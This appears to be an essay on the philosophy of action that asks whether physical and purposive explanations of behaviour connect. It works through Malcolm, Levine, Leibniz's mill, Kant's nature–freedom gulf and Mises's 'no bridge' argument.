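# Physical causes and human purposes: whether anything connects the two kinds of explanation

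## Two ways of explaining what a person does

Philosophers and scientists explain what a person does either as the motion of a body, with causes in nerves and muscles, or as an action that the person performs for a purpose. Most people use both explanations every day without trouble. The philosophical question is whether anything connects them, that is, whether someone who knew everything about the motions and their causes would thereby know, or could work out, what the person was trying to do. Immanuel Kant wrote that no one can build a bridge from the realm of nature to that of freedom, and the economist Ludwig von Mises wrote that no bridge connects the physical world with thought, valuation and purposeful action "as far as we can see today". The question now also arises for AI systems. Engineers can record every internal state of such a system, but people dispute whether it has purposes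 at all.

Suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and he climbs a ladder to get it back. The philosopher Norman Malcolm used this case in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968) to argue that if the climb had a complete neural explanation, the man's intention would play no part in it. For now, the case illustrates the two kinds of explanation.

Electrical and chemical changes in the man's nervous tissue make his muscles contract, and the contractions lift his feet and close his hands on the rungs. This explanation is mechanistic because it accounts for behaviour by physical states and the laws or regularities that link them. Malcolm writes it as a deduction: whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m; this man has structure S and is in state q; so he makes movement m. The hat is part of this explanation only as an object that reflects light into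 his eyes.

A purposive explanation explains the climb by what the man wanted, believed and aimed at. He wants his hat, he believes he has to climb the ladder to get it, nothing stands in the way, and so he climbs. The possible obstacles show how far apart the two explanations are. Those in the neural explanation include a broken arm or an arm tied to the body, while for the purposive one Malcolm lists a fear of ladders, the belief that someone will take the ladder away while the man is on the roof, and the thought that he will look ridiculous.

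Strictly, a neural explanation covers movements and a purposive one covers actions. If the man stumbles against the ladder and the jolt shakes the hat loose, he has got it down by accident. Calling what he did an action, without qualification, implies that he intended the result.

An *intention* is an agent's aim or plan in acting, here to fetch the hat. *Intentionality* is a wider notion, the property of being about something, which beliefs, desires and sentences have as well as intentions. The man's belief is about his hat even if the hat has already slid off the far side of the roof and the belief is false. Intentionality also depends on how one describes its object. Suppose the hat is the oldest object on the roof. A ladder that touches the hat also touches the oldest object on the roof, but the man can want the hat without wanting the oldest object on the roof. *Valuation* is an agent's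 ranking of possible states of affairs as better or worse, which shows in choice. This man ranks climbing up and getting his hat above staying on the ground without it. Another man with the same beliefs, who minded looking foolish more than losing a hat, would stay down.

The mechanistic explanation seems to leave nothing out, since one can trace the movement of a foot back through muscle, nerve, brain and eye to the light from the roof without leaving physics. Most physicalists generalise this into *causal closure*, the thesis that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. A precursor of the idea appears in Leibniz's *Monadology* (1714). Descartes had accepted that the soul cannot add force to the body, but thought that it could still change the direction in which bodies move. Leibniz replied that total direction is also conserved, which rules this out. Closure became the scientific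 consensus only recently, however. According to Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, scientists remained open to special mental forces until the middle of the twentieth century, when detailed knowledge of the electrochemistry of neurons persuaded the mainstream that there was no place for them. Closure is also a weaker thesis than it may sound, since it does not by itself rule out other causes alongside the sufficient physical one.

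### Three gaps

An explanatory gap exists where a full description of one kind fails to make intelligible why the facts of another kind hold. People often run three such gaps together:

- why a physical state feels like anything;
- how a physical state can be about anything;
- how movements come to have a purpose.

The phrase "explanatory gap" comes from work on feeling. In *Materialism and Qualia*, the philosopher Joseph Levine (1983) compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Before people knew about molecules, they knew heat by its effects, such as warming the skin, expanding the mercury in a thermometer and making some gases rise. Once physics and chemistry show how moving molecules do all this, nothing about heat remains to be explained. In the case of pain, a sharp object excites nerve endings,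 these excite the C-fibres, and the C-fibres set off avoidance. Discovering this mechanism explains pain's causal role but not why the process hurts, or why it feels this way and not some other way. Levine made the same point about colour: it is as easy to imagine the physical process for seeing green going with the experience of a ripe red apple as with that of a cucumber.

Levine drew a conclusion about understanding and left open what the world is made of. Pain may well be a physical state, and we would still not see why that state should hurt. (His later work, according to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, doubts that physicalism can meet the demand and has moved towards strong emergentism, on which experience is something basic and new.)

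Whether anything connects physical causes and purposes is a question about aboutness and purpose, and feeling matters to it only so far as it bears on those. Solving the problem of feeling might not help. The man's belief that his hat is on the roof has no very distinctive feel, and he presumably keeps it while his whole attention is on his footing. A theory of feeling, even one that explained why C-fibre firing hurts, would not tell us why that state of his brain is about a hat and not about the gutter. Feeling does not determine purpose either, since two men could climb with the same ache in the same knee, one to fetch a hat and the other to inspect the roof.

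Levine's own argument points the same way, since he thought that mechanism explains the causal role of pain and leaves out only the feel. If wanting a hat is mostly a matter of what the state does (it sends him for the ladder and stops when he has the hat), then on his view mechanism may explain it too, though that is a big assumption. Someone might also hold that only a conscious being can want or mean anything, in which case the problem of feeling comes first. But even then, we would still need to explain what makes a given experience an experience of a hat.

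### Leibniz's mill

The best-known illustration of the gap about aboutness is much older than the one about pain. Leibniz imagined a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts that work on one another, "and never anything by which to explain a perception". Similarly, a visitor to the brain of the man on the ladder would find plenty of chemistry but nothing visibly about a hat.

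Many readers take the mill for an early version of Levine's gap, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* presents it as an argument that mechanical principles cannot account for consciousness. Crane disagrees in *Leibniz and the Problem of Consciousness*, and the text supports him on this point. A few paragraphs before the mill, Leibniz defines perception as a state that represents many things within a single simple thing, and he expressly distinguishes it from consciousness. He also argues that we have perceptions while unconscious, because a perception can come only from an earlier perception, so a person who wakes from a stupor must have been perceiving before he woke. The mill's official subject is representation, although the example can also be used to argue about consciousness, since Leibniz's machine feels as well.

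On Crane's reading, Leibniz had already decided that only a thing without parts can perceive, and the mill merely illustrates what follows for machines, which all have parts. If so, anyone who sees no reason to believe in partless substances can ignore it. Duncan's *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* (2012) finds an argument in the passage that starts from the inexplicability of perception and does not depend on that assumption. Crane reports an objection by John Searle that applies to this version. A visitor small enough to walk around inside a water molecule would find nothing there to explain why water is wet, yet water's molecular structure does explain it. The objection seems right, because failing to see a perception among the parts is weak evidence that the parts, properly understood together, do not amount to one.

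Leibniz gave every human action both kinds of explanation. He said that an infinity of shapes and motions enters into the efficient cause of his writing (what produces it), and an infinity of small inclinations of his soul enters into its final cause (what it is for). He held that bodies follow laws of motion, souls follow ends and means, and neither influences the other. In his view, they agree because God arranged it from the start.

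### Five things a bridge could be

So Leibniz held that body and soul correspond perfectly but do not act on each other. Whether he accepted a bridge between them depends on the meaning of "bridge", which could mean at least five things.

| Sense of "bridge" | What it would mean for the man on the ladder |
|---|---|
| Dependence | Nobody could differ from him in purpose without some physical difference as well |
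| Law | A regularity links some kind of physical state with the intention to fetch a hat |
| Derivation | From a full physical description, with no linking law added, one could deduce that he is after his hat |
| Causal influence | His wanting the hat makes a difference to how his limbs move |
| Practical inference | Someone who knows his purpose can use it to predict or change his movements, or use physical knowledge to predict or change his purpose |

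The technical term for dependence is *supervenience*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates it with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, because the colours cannot differ unless the molecules do. The colours therefore supervene on the molecules. The copy has a different painter and may sell for a different price, so authorship and price do not. Donald Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970 in *Mental Events*, where he suggested that two events cannot be alike in all physical respects and differ in some mental respect.

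This kind of dependence is easy to accept and settles little. The word "cannot" may mean only that the laws of nature forbid the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that just about everyone accepts that the mind depends on the body in this sense, including dualists, who think that mind and body are different things. Supervenience also does not explain why the two sets of facts vary together.

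If purposes depend on physical facts, those facts include a person's surroundings and probably his history, so a complete account of his nerves and muscles would not be enough to determine his purposes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* describes an exact duplicate of a person who lives where people use "arthritis" for various conditions besides inflamed joints. The duplicate's "arthritis" thoughts seem to differ in content from the original's, though nothing inside the two bodies differs. Likewise, a perfect duplicate of our man, on a ladder against another house, is trying to get a different hat.

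Mental states can depend on physical states even if no law connects the two. The intention to fetch a hat might rest on one pattern of brain activity today and a different one tomorrow, or in another person, which philosophers call *multiple realisation*. Each case would depend on its physical basis, but there need be no manageable regularity that covers them all. *Are There Psychophysical Laws?*, by McGinn, separates strict laws, which have no exceptions, from generalisations that hold with some probability or other things being equal. Davidson accepted that the mental depends on the physical but denied that any strict law links them. His view is compatible with rough regularities, which may be all that a doctor or a neighbour ever uses.

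A law would not amount to a derivation either. Suppose neuroscientists found that, without exception, whenever a brain is in state q, in suitable surroundings, its owner intends to fetch a hat. They could then calculate the man's purpose from a scan. But the law would be a premise added to the physical description, and it might still be unclear why q goes with that intention rather than an intention to clean the gutter. Levine makes this point about pain, where a true identity statement would allow any number of deductions but still leave the connection a brute fact. He grants that physics has brute facts, such as the value of the gravitational constant, but finds it odd that a new one should first turn up in something as highly organised as a brain.

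A fact can also depend on other facts without being deducible from them. Bertrand Russell's example was general facts. We cannot deduce from a list of the individual things on a roof, however long, that there is only one hat up there, unless we add that the list is complete. Yet two roofs with exactly the same individual things on them could not differ in whether there was only one hat.

Dependence and law can both hold without causal influence. An epiphenomenalist believes that the man's brain state causes both his climbing and his intention to climb, but that the intention itself causes nothing. Malcolm thought this absurd because, if the two effects have only a common cause, the same brain state could always produce climbing together with an intention not to climb, and people could go through life intending the opposite of everything they did. This objection is strongest if the link between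 brain state and intention is a brute law, and weaker if the intention can be derived from the brain state, since the mismatch would then be impossible.

It is harder to see how mental events could influence physical ones without a strict psychophysical law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that if strict laws cover every case of cause and effect, then an intention that moves a leg seems to require a strict law about intentions and legs. Davidson answered that the law may cover the same two events under purely physical descriptions.

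Practical inference requires the least. A neighbour who has never heard of a neuron can find out what the man wants and predict where his feet will be in a minute. She can also tell him that the hat on the roof is somebody else's and that his own is in the hall, and he will probably come down. She can do all this without a derivation or a strict law. Her predictions would be just as accurate in Leibniz's world, where desires never move limbs, so her success is poor evidence that the man's purposes influence his body. Derivation is also possible without practical inference. The man's purpose might follow from a complete description of every particle in and around him, even if no one could collect the description or finish the calculation before he had retrieved his hat and come down.

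## Kant on nature and freedom

Kant held that natural causes make everything a person does inevitable, but that we are still right to blame people for what they do. He first explained how both could be true in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). His 1790 claim that no one can build a bridge between nature and freedom is hard to understand without that explanation.

### The Third Antinomy

An antinomy is a pair of contradictory claims, each of which seems to have a sound proof. Kant thought that people run into four of them when they reason about the world as a whole. The thesis of the third is that we must assume causation through freedom as well as natural causes. The antithesis is that there is no freedom and everything happens according to laws of nature. Freedom here means transcendental freedom, Kant's term for the power to begin a state, with all its consequences, without an earlier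 cause determining one to do so.

Each proof starts by assuming the opposite of what it is meant to establish. The proof of the thesis runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that all causes are natural. Then everything that happens follows by a rule from an earlier state.
2. That earlier state must itself have come into being, since if it had always existed, its effect would always have existed too.
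3. So it also needs an earlier cause, and so on. The series of causes has no first member and is never complete.
4. But the law of nature is that nothing happens without a sufficient cause, and an incomplete series never supplies one.
5. The supposition therefore contradicts itself, and some cause must begin a series spontaneously.

The fourth step is the weak one, because someone who believes only in natural causes can answer that each event has a sufficient cause in the state just before it, and that a series without a beginning leaves no event without a cause. Readers have disagreed about the argument since at least Schopenhauer. Dyck writes in *The Thesis Argument of Kant's Third Antinomy* that critics have dismissed the most plausible reconstructions as question-begging, as confused about the principle of sufficient reason, or as attacks on a straw man. Even if the proof works, it requires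 only one free beginning, at the origin of the world. Kant adds that once we have admitted such a power, we may also ascribe it to things within the world. He says that if he now gets up from his chair in complete freedom, he starts a new series, whose beginning is first in the order of causes but not in time.

For the antithesis, suppose that somebody does have this power. At first he is not acting, and then he acts. If the act is a first beginning, nothing in his earlier state leads to it. Kant thought that we can have coherent experience of a world only if its events follow from earlier ones by rules. Without such rules, we could hardly tell experience from dreaming. An act that followed from nothing earlier could therefore never be part of experience. Giving freedom its own laws would not help, because freedom determined by laws would be "nature under another name".

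This antithesis is stronger than causal closure, which concerns only physical effects. Kant's principle also covers thoughts and feelings, since they too occur in time.

### One act with two characters

Kant argues that both sides mistakenly assume that things in space and time exist that way independently of us. Earlier in the book he had argued that space and time are forms of human perception, so they belong only to *phenomena*, things as they appear in experience. We can think about *noumena*, things considered in themselves apart from those forms, but we cannot know them. Kant says that if phenomena were things in themselves, freedom would be impossible, because natural causes would be the complete cause of every event. But if phenomena are appearances of something else, that something may also be a cause, and because it is not in time, nothing earlier determines it. The antithesis is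 then true of all phenomena, and the thesis may be true of what underlies them.

Kant could not use this solution for the first two antinomies, on whether the world has limits and whether matter has smallest parts. A part of something in space must also be in space, whereas a cause need not be the same kind of thing as its effect.

Kant holds that every cause has a character, the law by which it produces its effects, and that a person has two. His *empirical character* is the regularity in his actions, which follow by natural law from that character and his circumstances. His *intelligible character* is the noumenal ground of those same actions. Nothing begins or changes in it, and other people know it only through the empirical character, which is its sign.

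Kant's example in the *Critique of Pure Reason* is a malicious lie that has caused some confusion in society. We first look for the liar's motives and trace his empirical character to its sources: a defective education, bad company, a natural insensitivity to shame, thoughtlessness, and whatever provoked him on the occasion. We do this just as we would look for the causes of any other natural event. Kant thought that if we could investigate all the appearances of people's wills exhaustively, we could predict every human action with certainty.

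Yet we blame the liar, according to Kant, because reason could and should have led him to act otherwise. Kant writes that "in the moment when he utters the lie, the guilt is entirely his." We do not blame him for his disposition or his past, which we set aside as if it had never happened.

Kant's evidence that reason can be a cause is the word "ought". He argues that nature contains only what was, is and will be, and that asking what ought to happen in it is as absurd as asking what properties a circle ought to have. Any number of natural impulses can make the liar want to tell the truth, but Kant thinks they can never make him think that he ought to. If that thought ever moves him, something other than an appearance has had an effect.

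Kant offers the lie as an illustration and says explicitly that it proves nothing. It shows what we assume when we blame someone, and that assumption might be wrong. He admits in a footnote that we can never know how much of a person's character comes from freedom and how much from a good or bad temperament, so we cannot judge anyone, including ourselves, with perfect justice.

Kant claims equally little for the solution as a whole. He says he has tried to show only that causality through freedom is "at least not incompatible with nature", not that freedom is real or even possible. He does not explain how it works, but he thinks we are no better off with natural causation, since we learn from experience that the existence of one thing determines the existence of another without understanding how it can. *The Third Antinomy Resolved* points out that Kant's argument leaves room for the thesis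 to be necessarily false. The laws of nature do not rule freedom out, but the idea of freedom could still contradict itself, and Kant never claims to have proved by theoretical argument that it does not.

One objection to Kant's view is that a timeless choice seems unable to account for a particular act at a particular time. Kant says that reason is present in all a man's actions and is always the same. If so, it is hard to see how reason could be responsible for the liar's lie on Tuesday, when the same man told the truth on Monday.

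A defender can reply that the liar's intelligible character does not have to explain the timing of the lie. The rule for square numbers makes the seventh one 49, although the rule itself has no place in the sequence. Likewise, the intelligible character might fix what sort of man he is, say one who lies under pressure if he expects to get away with it, and the events of Tuesday then explain why he lied on Tuesday. Kant supports this reading when he says that a man's empirical character and other natural causes together determine each act, and that a different intelligible character would have given a different empirical one.

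This seems a good answer about timing, but it raises a harder problem, because the liar is now responsible for his whole character, which Kant has just traced in part to a bad education that other people gave him. If his timeless choice had been different, either his education would have been different or the same education would have affected him differently. In the first case, his choice seems to extend to what his teachers did and, by the same reasoning, to whatever made them such teachers before he was born. In the second, the natural laws that connect upbringing with character depend on the choices of the people they govern, which is odd for laws of nature. Reform is also puzzling, because a man who becomes honest at forty must have chosen both the dishonest years and the honest ones in a single act outside time. Kant declines to discuss any of this, saying that we have no right to ask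 why an intelligible character should produce just this empirical character.

### Two standpoints, and one world or two

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant puts the contrast in terms of standpoints. A rational being can regard itself as part of the world of sense, under laws of nature, or as part of an intelligible world, under laws that come from reason alone. We take the first standpoint when we explain or predict behaviour, including our own, and the second when we decide what to do. A man wondering whether to lie cannot settle the matter by predicting from his upbringing that he probably will, because he still has to decide. Kant argues that a being that can act only under the idea of freedom is for practical purposes really free. Every law that would bind a free being also binds it, whether or not anyone can prove that it is free.

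Scholars disagree about whether phenomena and noumena are two sets of things or one set considered in two ways. P. F. Strawson read Kant in the first way and thought the resulting doctrine incoherent, while Henry Allison defended the second reading. The *Critique of Pure Reason* contains passages that support each. Kant calls appearances "mere representations" and puts the intelligible cause outside the series of natural conditions, which suggests a second world. But he also says that the same event may result from nature in one relation and from freedom in another. He contrasts freedom with the necessary being of the fourth antinomy, which would have to exist entirely outside the world of sense. In the case of freedom, the thing itself belongs to the natural series and only its causality is intelligible. This favours the one-world reading, at least for human action.

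Both readings have a problem. If there are two worlds, the lie has a cause in each, and it is hard to see what the noumenal cause adds if the natural causes are sufficient. If there is one man whom we consider in two ways, the lie has no second cause, so this problem does not arise. But then we need to know how the lie can be inevitable even though he could have refrained from telling it. The easy answer is that "free" only expresses a way of regarding him, but that leaves open whether it is correct to regard him that way.

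### The gulf and the bridge

Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), describes nature and freedom as two jurisdictions over the same territory of experience. The understanding gives laws to nature, and reason gives laws to the will. Kant sees "a great gulf fixed" between nature and freedom, as though they were separate worlds, and nature has no power to influence freedom.

Kant assigns all rules of skill and prudence to the theory of nature, including those of land surveying, household management and instruction in how to be happy. He also places the will itself there, so far as natural motives move it. Only moral principles, which do not depend on what anybody happens to want, belong to freedom. The man on the ladder's wish to have his hat back and his knowledge of how to get it are therefore both on the side of nature, although Kant would add that the man is free to give up the hat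 if duty requires it. The liar's motives are on the same side, as part of his empirical character. Kant's gulf thus separates everything that people do from desire, including what they do on purpose, from what they ought to do. A modern reader would expect it to separate mechanistic from purposive explanation, but it does not, so his remark about the bridge doesn't support the view that science can never explain wanting a hat in terms of nerves.

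The remark comes in the last section of the introduction. Kant says there that the concept of freedom determines nothing about our theoretical knowledge of nature, and that the concept of nature determines nothing about the practical laws of freedom. "To that extent" it is "not possible to throw a bridge from the one realm to the other". (Mises later used the image for a different gap, between the physical world and thought.) Kant qualifies this in the next sentence by saying that nature cannot determine freedom, but freedom can have consequences in nature. It is meant to have them, because a moral law requires people to bring something about in the world they live in.

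When Kant calls something noumenal a "cause," he means only that it is the ground on which natural things produce an effect that conforms to their own laws and to the laws of reason. He also answers the objection that he lets nature influence freedom, since he speaks of nature as hindering or helping moral action. He replies that the hindrance is between one phenomenon and another. If fear keeps a witness from telling the truth, the fear conflicts with the witness's resolve as it appears in time, but does not affect the free ground of that resolve.

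Of the five possible bridges, Kant therefore rejects derivation in both directions. He accepts causal influence from freedom to nature, though in a sense of "cause" so thin that it may not amount to much. His view also includes something that looks like supervenience. If a different intelligible character would have given a different empirical one, then two people could not differ in intelligible character without differing in empirical character. But unlike a physicalist, who takes the natural facts to be basic, Kant takes the empirical character to be a consequence of the free, intelligible one.

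Freedom can take effect in nature only if moral aims can succeed there. Kant links nature and freedom through the concept of purposiveness, the fitness of things for an end, which he assigns to the power of judgement. Judgement is *determinant* when we apply a general rule we already have to a case, for instance when we infer that a particular change has a cause from the law that every change has one. It is *reflective* when it involves "finding the universal for the given particular", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* quotes him.

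Scientists are in the second position most of the time. They know that every change has a cause, but they cannot infer from this which particular laws there are, or even that the laws are few and orderly enough to discover. Kant argues that to look for these laws at all, people must assume that nature suits human understanding, as if some other understanding had arranged it for that purpose. He finds this assumption in old maxims such as "nature takes the shortest way" and "nature makes no leaps." It is a rule we give ourselves, not a claim about how nature came to suit our understanding.

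It is less clear how this helps with freedom. The idea seems to be that if we must already regard nature as suited to one human aim, knowledge, we can also regard it as suited to the aims that morality sets. This gives Kant a transition from one way of thinking to another, as he himself describes it, but purposiveness does not explain how a decision to be honest causes the physical movements of speech. He says that nature and freedom must have some common ground, but that we have no knowledge of it.

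### Purposes in living things

The second half of the *Critique of Judgement* applies the concept of purposiveness to living things. An anatomist who finds a valve in a vein asks what it is for, and the question helps her discover how it works. This leaves open whether the valve really has a purpose. Kant sets out two maxims that seem to conflict. The first is that we must judge the production of all material things to be possible by mechanical laws alone. The second is that we cannot judge some products of nature in that way, and need the idea of final causes, or ends, for them.

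The two principles would contradict each other as claims about what is possible in the world, and Kant thinks nobody could prove either, but they are compatible as rules of inquiry. Accepting that one must look for a mechanism as far as one can does not imply that mechanism is all there is. The anatomist can therefore follow both rules, though Kant insists that she never stop looking for mechanisms, because without that search there is no proper knowledge of nature.

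In Kant's terms, teleological judgement is thus *regulative*, meaning that it guides inquiry, and not *constitutive*, meaning that it tells us what the object is. He gives two main reasons. The first is that we never observe purposes in organisms. We see the valve and the blood, and add the idea of design when we reflect on them. The second is that the concept of a natural purpose combines two claims that we cannot reconcile. As a product of nature, the valve had to come about as it did. As something with a purpose, it has a form that could have been quite different under the laws of motion alone. If both claims are true, they must have a common ground outside anything we can experience, and we know nothing about that ground.

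Kant therefore separates two statements that people easily confuse. One is that only a cause that acts by design could have produced a certain thing. The other is that human beings, given the way their minds work, cannot conceive of its production otherwise. He asserts only the second. It is absurd, he says, to hope for another Newton who will explain the production of a blade of grass by natural laws that no design has ordered. He then asks how we could know that nature does not contain a sufficient mechanical ground for the grass all the same, and answers that we could not. He traces the limit to the human understanding, which has to proceed from general laws to particular cases and so finds in the particulars a great deal that the laws do not settle. A different kind of understanding might see no distinction between mechanism and purpose at all. (Modern accounts of purpose by feedback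 and natural selection claim that the human kind can manage more than Kant allowed.)

Kant says that causation through purposes certainly has objective reality in human art. The maker of a watch has the watch in mind before it exists. The idea is regulative when we extend it to things that nobody made, which we judge as if they had been made for a purpose.

### What we must think and what is true

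Kant himself says of the grass that we may be unable to avoid thinking of it in a way that is false. The same worry applies to freedom. Perhaps a man who deliberates has to regard his choice as open, even though a spectator who knew enough could have predicted it a week earlier. If we cannot infer a designer from having to think of one, it is unclear why we should infer freedom from having to act under the idea of it.

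The best reply is that the standpoint of freedom is harder to give up than any belief about grass. Someone who raises the objection asks others to accept it because there are good reasons for it, and believes that he accepted it for those reasons himself. In the *Groundwork* Kant says that nobody can think of his own reason as consciously taking direction from outside, since he would then be ascribing his judgements to an impulse. So the objector has to take up the standpoint of freedom to argue against it. And because the solution of the antinomy shows that natural science cannot refute freedom, he need not treat freedom as an illusion.

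This shows that people who argue must treat themselves as able to respond to reasons, but not that their reasoning lacks sufficient natural causes. A man who concludes that his hat is on the roof because he can see it there has a good reason for his conclusion, even if each step from his eyes to that conclusion was inevitable.

Kant also appeals to our consciousness of a moral command. Here too he treats freedom as a regulative principle. He says this principle does not determine what freedom is as a form of causality, but makes acting on the idea of freedom a command for everyone, no less valid than if it did. That may be enough for someone deciding what to do. It is not enough for blame, because Kant blames the liar on the ground that he could have told the truth. An opponent can accept that everyone ought to be honest and still doubt that this man could have been honest when he lied.

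## Mises on the external world and purposeful action

Mises located the gap between physical causes and human purposes in a different place from Kant, and for more practical reasons. He wanted to defend economics against critics who accepted only the methods of the natural sciences. In *Human Action* (1949), he treated economics as part of a general science of action, which he called *praxeology*. The book's first chapter, available online from the Mises Institute, defines human action as "purposeful behavior".

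### Action and its conditions

For Mises, the opposite of action is a bodily reaction that the person cannot control. If a man swallows poison, his body's defensive response is a reaction, but taking an antidote is an action. Doing nothing can also be an action, as when a man could fetch his hat from the roof but leaves it there. Merely wishing for something, such as sunshine on a cloudy day, is not an action.

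Mises names three conditions without which nobody acts. A person must feel some uneasiness with things as they are, imagine a situation that would suit him better, and expect that something he does can remove or reduce the uneasiness. The man on the ladder minds that his hat is on the roof, pictures himself wearing it again, and expects the ladder to get him there. If he didn't mind, he would have no motive, and if there were no way onto the roof, he would have to put up with the loss. The uneasiness can also be about other people's troubles. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, Mises (1962) drew the odd but consistent conclusion that an almighty God does not act, since nothing could leave him dissatisfied.

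This definition covers any end and any means, whether or not the means work. When Mises says that all action is rational, he means only that the person uses some means for some end. A peasant who lights a candle to his patron saint for a good harvest acts just as much as one who buys fertiliser. Mises also describes action as conscious, yet he counts a murderer driven by a subconscious urge as acting. He can do so because the murderer aims at something, even if he has no idea why he wants it. Praxeology starts from the wants people have, and how they came to have them is a question for psychology.

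### "No bridge connects"

The remark about the bridge concerns the origin of those wants. In the third section of the chapter, Mises contrasts the external world of physical, chemical and physiological events with the internal world of thought, feeling, valuation and purposeful action. He writes: "No bridge connects—as far as we can see today—these two spheres." His argument runs roughly as follows:

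1. Nobody knows how physical and physiological events produce definite thoughts and valuations in a person.
2. Identical external events sometimes meet with different responses, and different events with the same response, and nobody knows why.
3. If science cannot trace something back to anything else, it has to treat it as an *ultimate given*, a fact from which inquiry starts.
4. So, at least for now, science must treat human action as an ultimate given and study it as such.

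Mises concludes that studying action requires different methods from studying physical events, whatever the mind consists of. This position, *methodological dualism*, leaves materialism undecided. Mises calls the belief that material processes alone produce thought and will a metaphysical hypothesis, and says we may or may not believe that science will one day explain a judgment of value as it explains a chemical compound. In *Theory and History*, Mises (1957) likewise writes that it would be preposterous to treat people's failure to bridge mind and matter as proof that they are two kinds of thing. He holds that science must adopt a dualistic approach "at least for the time being", as a matter of method.

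Mises thought that the behaviour of atoms was also an ultimate given for the physicists of his day, so the status is not special to minds. He also thought that science often progresses by explaining what people had previously taken as given.

Mises therefore denies less than the image suggests. Of the five things a bridge could be, he denies that anyone has two, a law or a derivation from physical events to valuations. He accepts something like dependence, since he says we may fairly assume that valuations depend absolutely on their causes. He also accepts causal influence, and in *The Ultimate Foundation* he calls judgments of value a necessary link in the chains of events that produce certain physical changes. He also thinks people predict one another fairly well from what they know of each other's characters, by the method that Weber and other German writers called understanding.

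### A machine that answers every second coin

The second premise is the easiest to test. Suppose a machine dispenses a chocolate bar on every second coin. The first coin lifts a catch inside, and nothing comes out. The second coin releases a bar and lets the catch drop, which resets the machine. A customer who sees only the slot and the tray finds that the same kind of coin gets him nothing the first time and a chocolate bar the next. Two of these machines respond differently to identical coins if one has already taken a coin and the other hasn't. If the slot takes coins of two sizes, different coins can also get the same response.

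The second premise's entire description of people is also true of this machine, but nobody would conclude that there is a gulf between coins and chocolate. The customer just doesn't know the position of the catch. Variable response is therefore evidence of a hidden internal state, but it isn't evidence about whether that state is physical.

Mises had the materials for this answer himself. In *The Ultimate Foundation* he says that if A leads to P in some percentage of cases and to Q in the rest, we must assume that better knowledge will split A into two factors, one that always leads to P and one that always leads to Q. With the machine, the two factors are a coin when the catch is up and a coin when it is down. He says in *Theory and History* that when scientists find only a frequent connection, as biologists often do, they likewise assume that a strict regularity exists and blame their methods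 for not finding it.

But when he turns to human action in the same book, he says that people have found no fixed patterns of stimulus and response because there are none: "What does not exist cannot be discovered." This is much firmer than "as far as we can see today", and it is hard to see what justifies it, since the evidence in both cases is that like causes seem to have unlike effects. He was also a determinist, who thought that each of a man's actions is the inevitable result of what he has inherited and experienced, and that an omniscient being might have foreseen all his choices. If so, something regular must connect the man's state and circumstances with what he does.

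A more charitable reading is that no usable regularity exists. The machine keeps returning to its two states. A person's state includes the effects of everything that has happened to him, so it may never recur, in him or in anyone else. This would explain why Mises so harshly criticized econometricians, the economists who estimate numerical relations from statistics, for treating a ratio that happened to hold for some years as a constant of nature. He may have been right about that, but a system that never repeats itself can still consist of parts that obey physical laws.

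A defender of Mises could also point out that he counts physiological events as external. The premise would then be that two people in exactly the same bodily state, brain included, can still respond differently to the same thing. If that were true, the mental would not supervene on the physical, and there would be a strong reason to doubt that physical science could ever explain action. But nobody has ever observed two people in the same brain state, and Mises offers no evidence of this kind, so there is no reason to believe the premise on this reading. The premise is true if "external events" means only the things that happen to a person, but then it gives no reason to doubt that physical science could explain action.

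So the argument depends on its first premise, that we do not know how physical events produce valuations. That ignorance was a good reason for choosing a method in 1949, but it can end, and neuroscientists have since found some brain activity that varies with how much people value things. In *The Ultimate Foundation*, Mises says that precisely this lack of knowledge makes the sciences of action fundamentally different from the natural sciences. That implies the difference would disappear if we learned how physical events produce valuations.

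Elsewhere in the book, though, he writes as if it never could. He says that the natural sciences have no tool for dealing with valuation and can contribute nothing to the description of human action. He adds that we don't even have a guess about how anyone might learn how ideas arise from a person's character and experience. The last statement is another report of ignorance, but the others are about what the natural sciences can do at all, so he needs a different argument for them.

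### Causes as seen by someone who acts

One candidate starts from Mises's argument that nobody can act without some grasp of cause and effect. The man climbs because he believes that the rungs will bear his weight and that the hat will still be there when he reaches the roof. In a world without regularities he might have wishes, but he would have no reason to do one thing about them rather than another. The converse does not hold, since people can know a cause they cannot influence, as astronomers do with an eclipse.

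Mises thinks people first looked for causes because they wanted to know where to interfere to make things turn out better. If he is right, our interest in causes grew out of our purposes. Physicists still have purposes when they set up experiments, even though purposes do not appear in their theories. Mises admits that his account is circular. People need to know causes to act successfully, and they can tell they have identified a cause correctly only because their actions succeed.

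This is a fair point against anyone who denies that people have purposes, but it does not show that purposes lack a physical explanation. Anatomists need eyes to do their work, and that does not stop them from studying eyes. The point also commits Mises to a regular connection from decisions to bodily movements, because nobody could plan anything if decisions did not dependably move limbs. He says we do not understand the connection in the other direction, from events in the world and the body to valuations.

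### The offer for sale

His argument against behaviourism is better. Behaviourists wanted to explain what people do as responses to stimuli, without mentioning what people mean or aim at. Mises replies that they cannot even describe the stimuli that way. For example, he says, one may call an offer to sell something a stimulus, but one cannot describe what is essential in it without the meaning it has for the parties.

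He does not develop the example further, but it is easy to add details. A price card in a grocer's window, a nod across a cattle market and a line of print in a newspaper may all be offers for sale. No physical feature common to all three distinguishes them from other cards, nods and lines of print. An actor who speaks a seller's words on stage makes no offer that the audience can accept. A behaviourist who wants to count how often people accept offers must first decide which events were offers, which requires asking what the parties thought they were doing.

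Mises thought that behaviourists make the same mistake with animals. They claim to leave purposes out, but they keep asking whether a behaviour succeeds or serves the animal, and they take these ideas from human action. He also wrote that a chemist can completely explain the firing of a gun without touching on anything that interests a historian, such as who wanted to kill whom.

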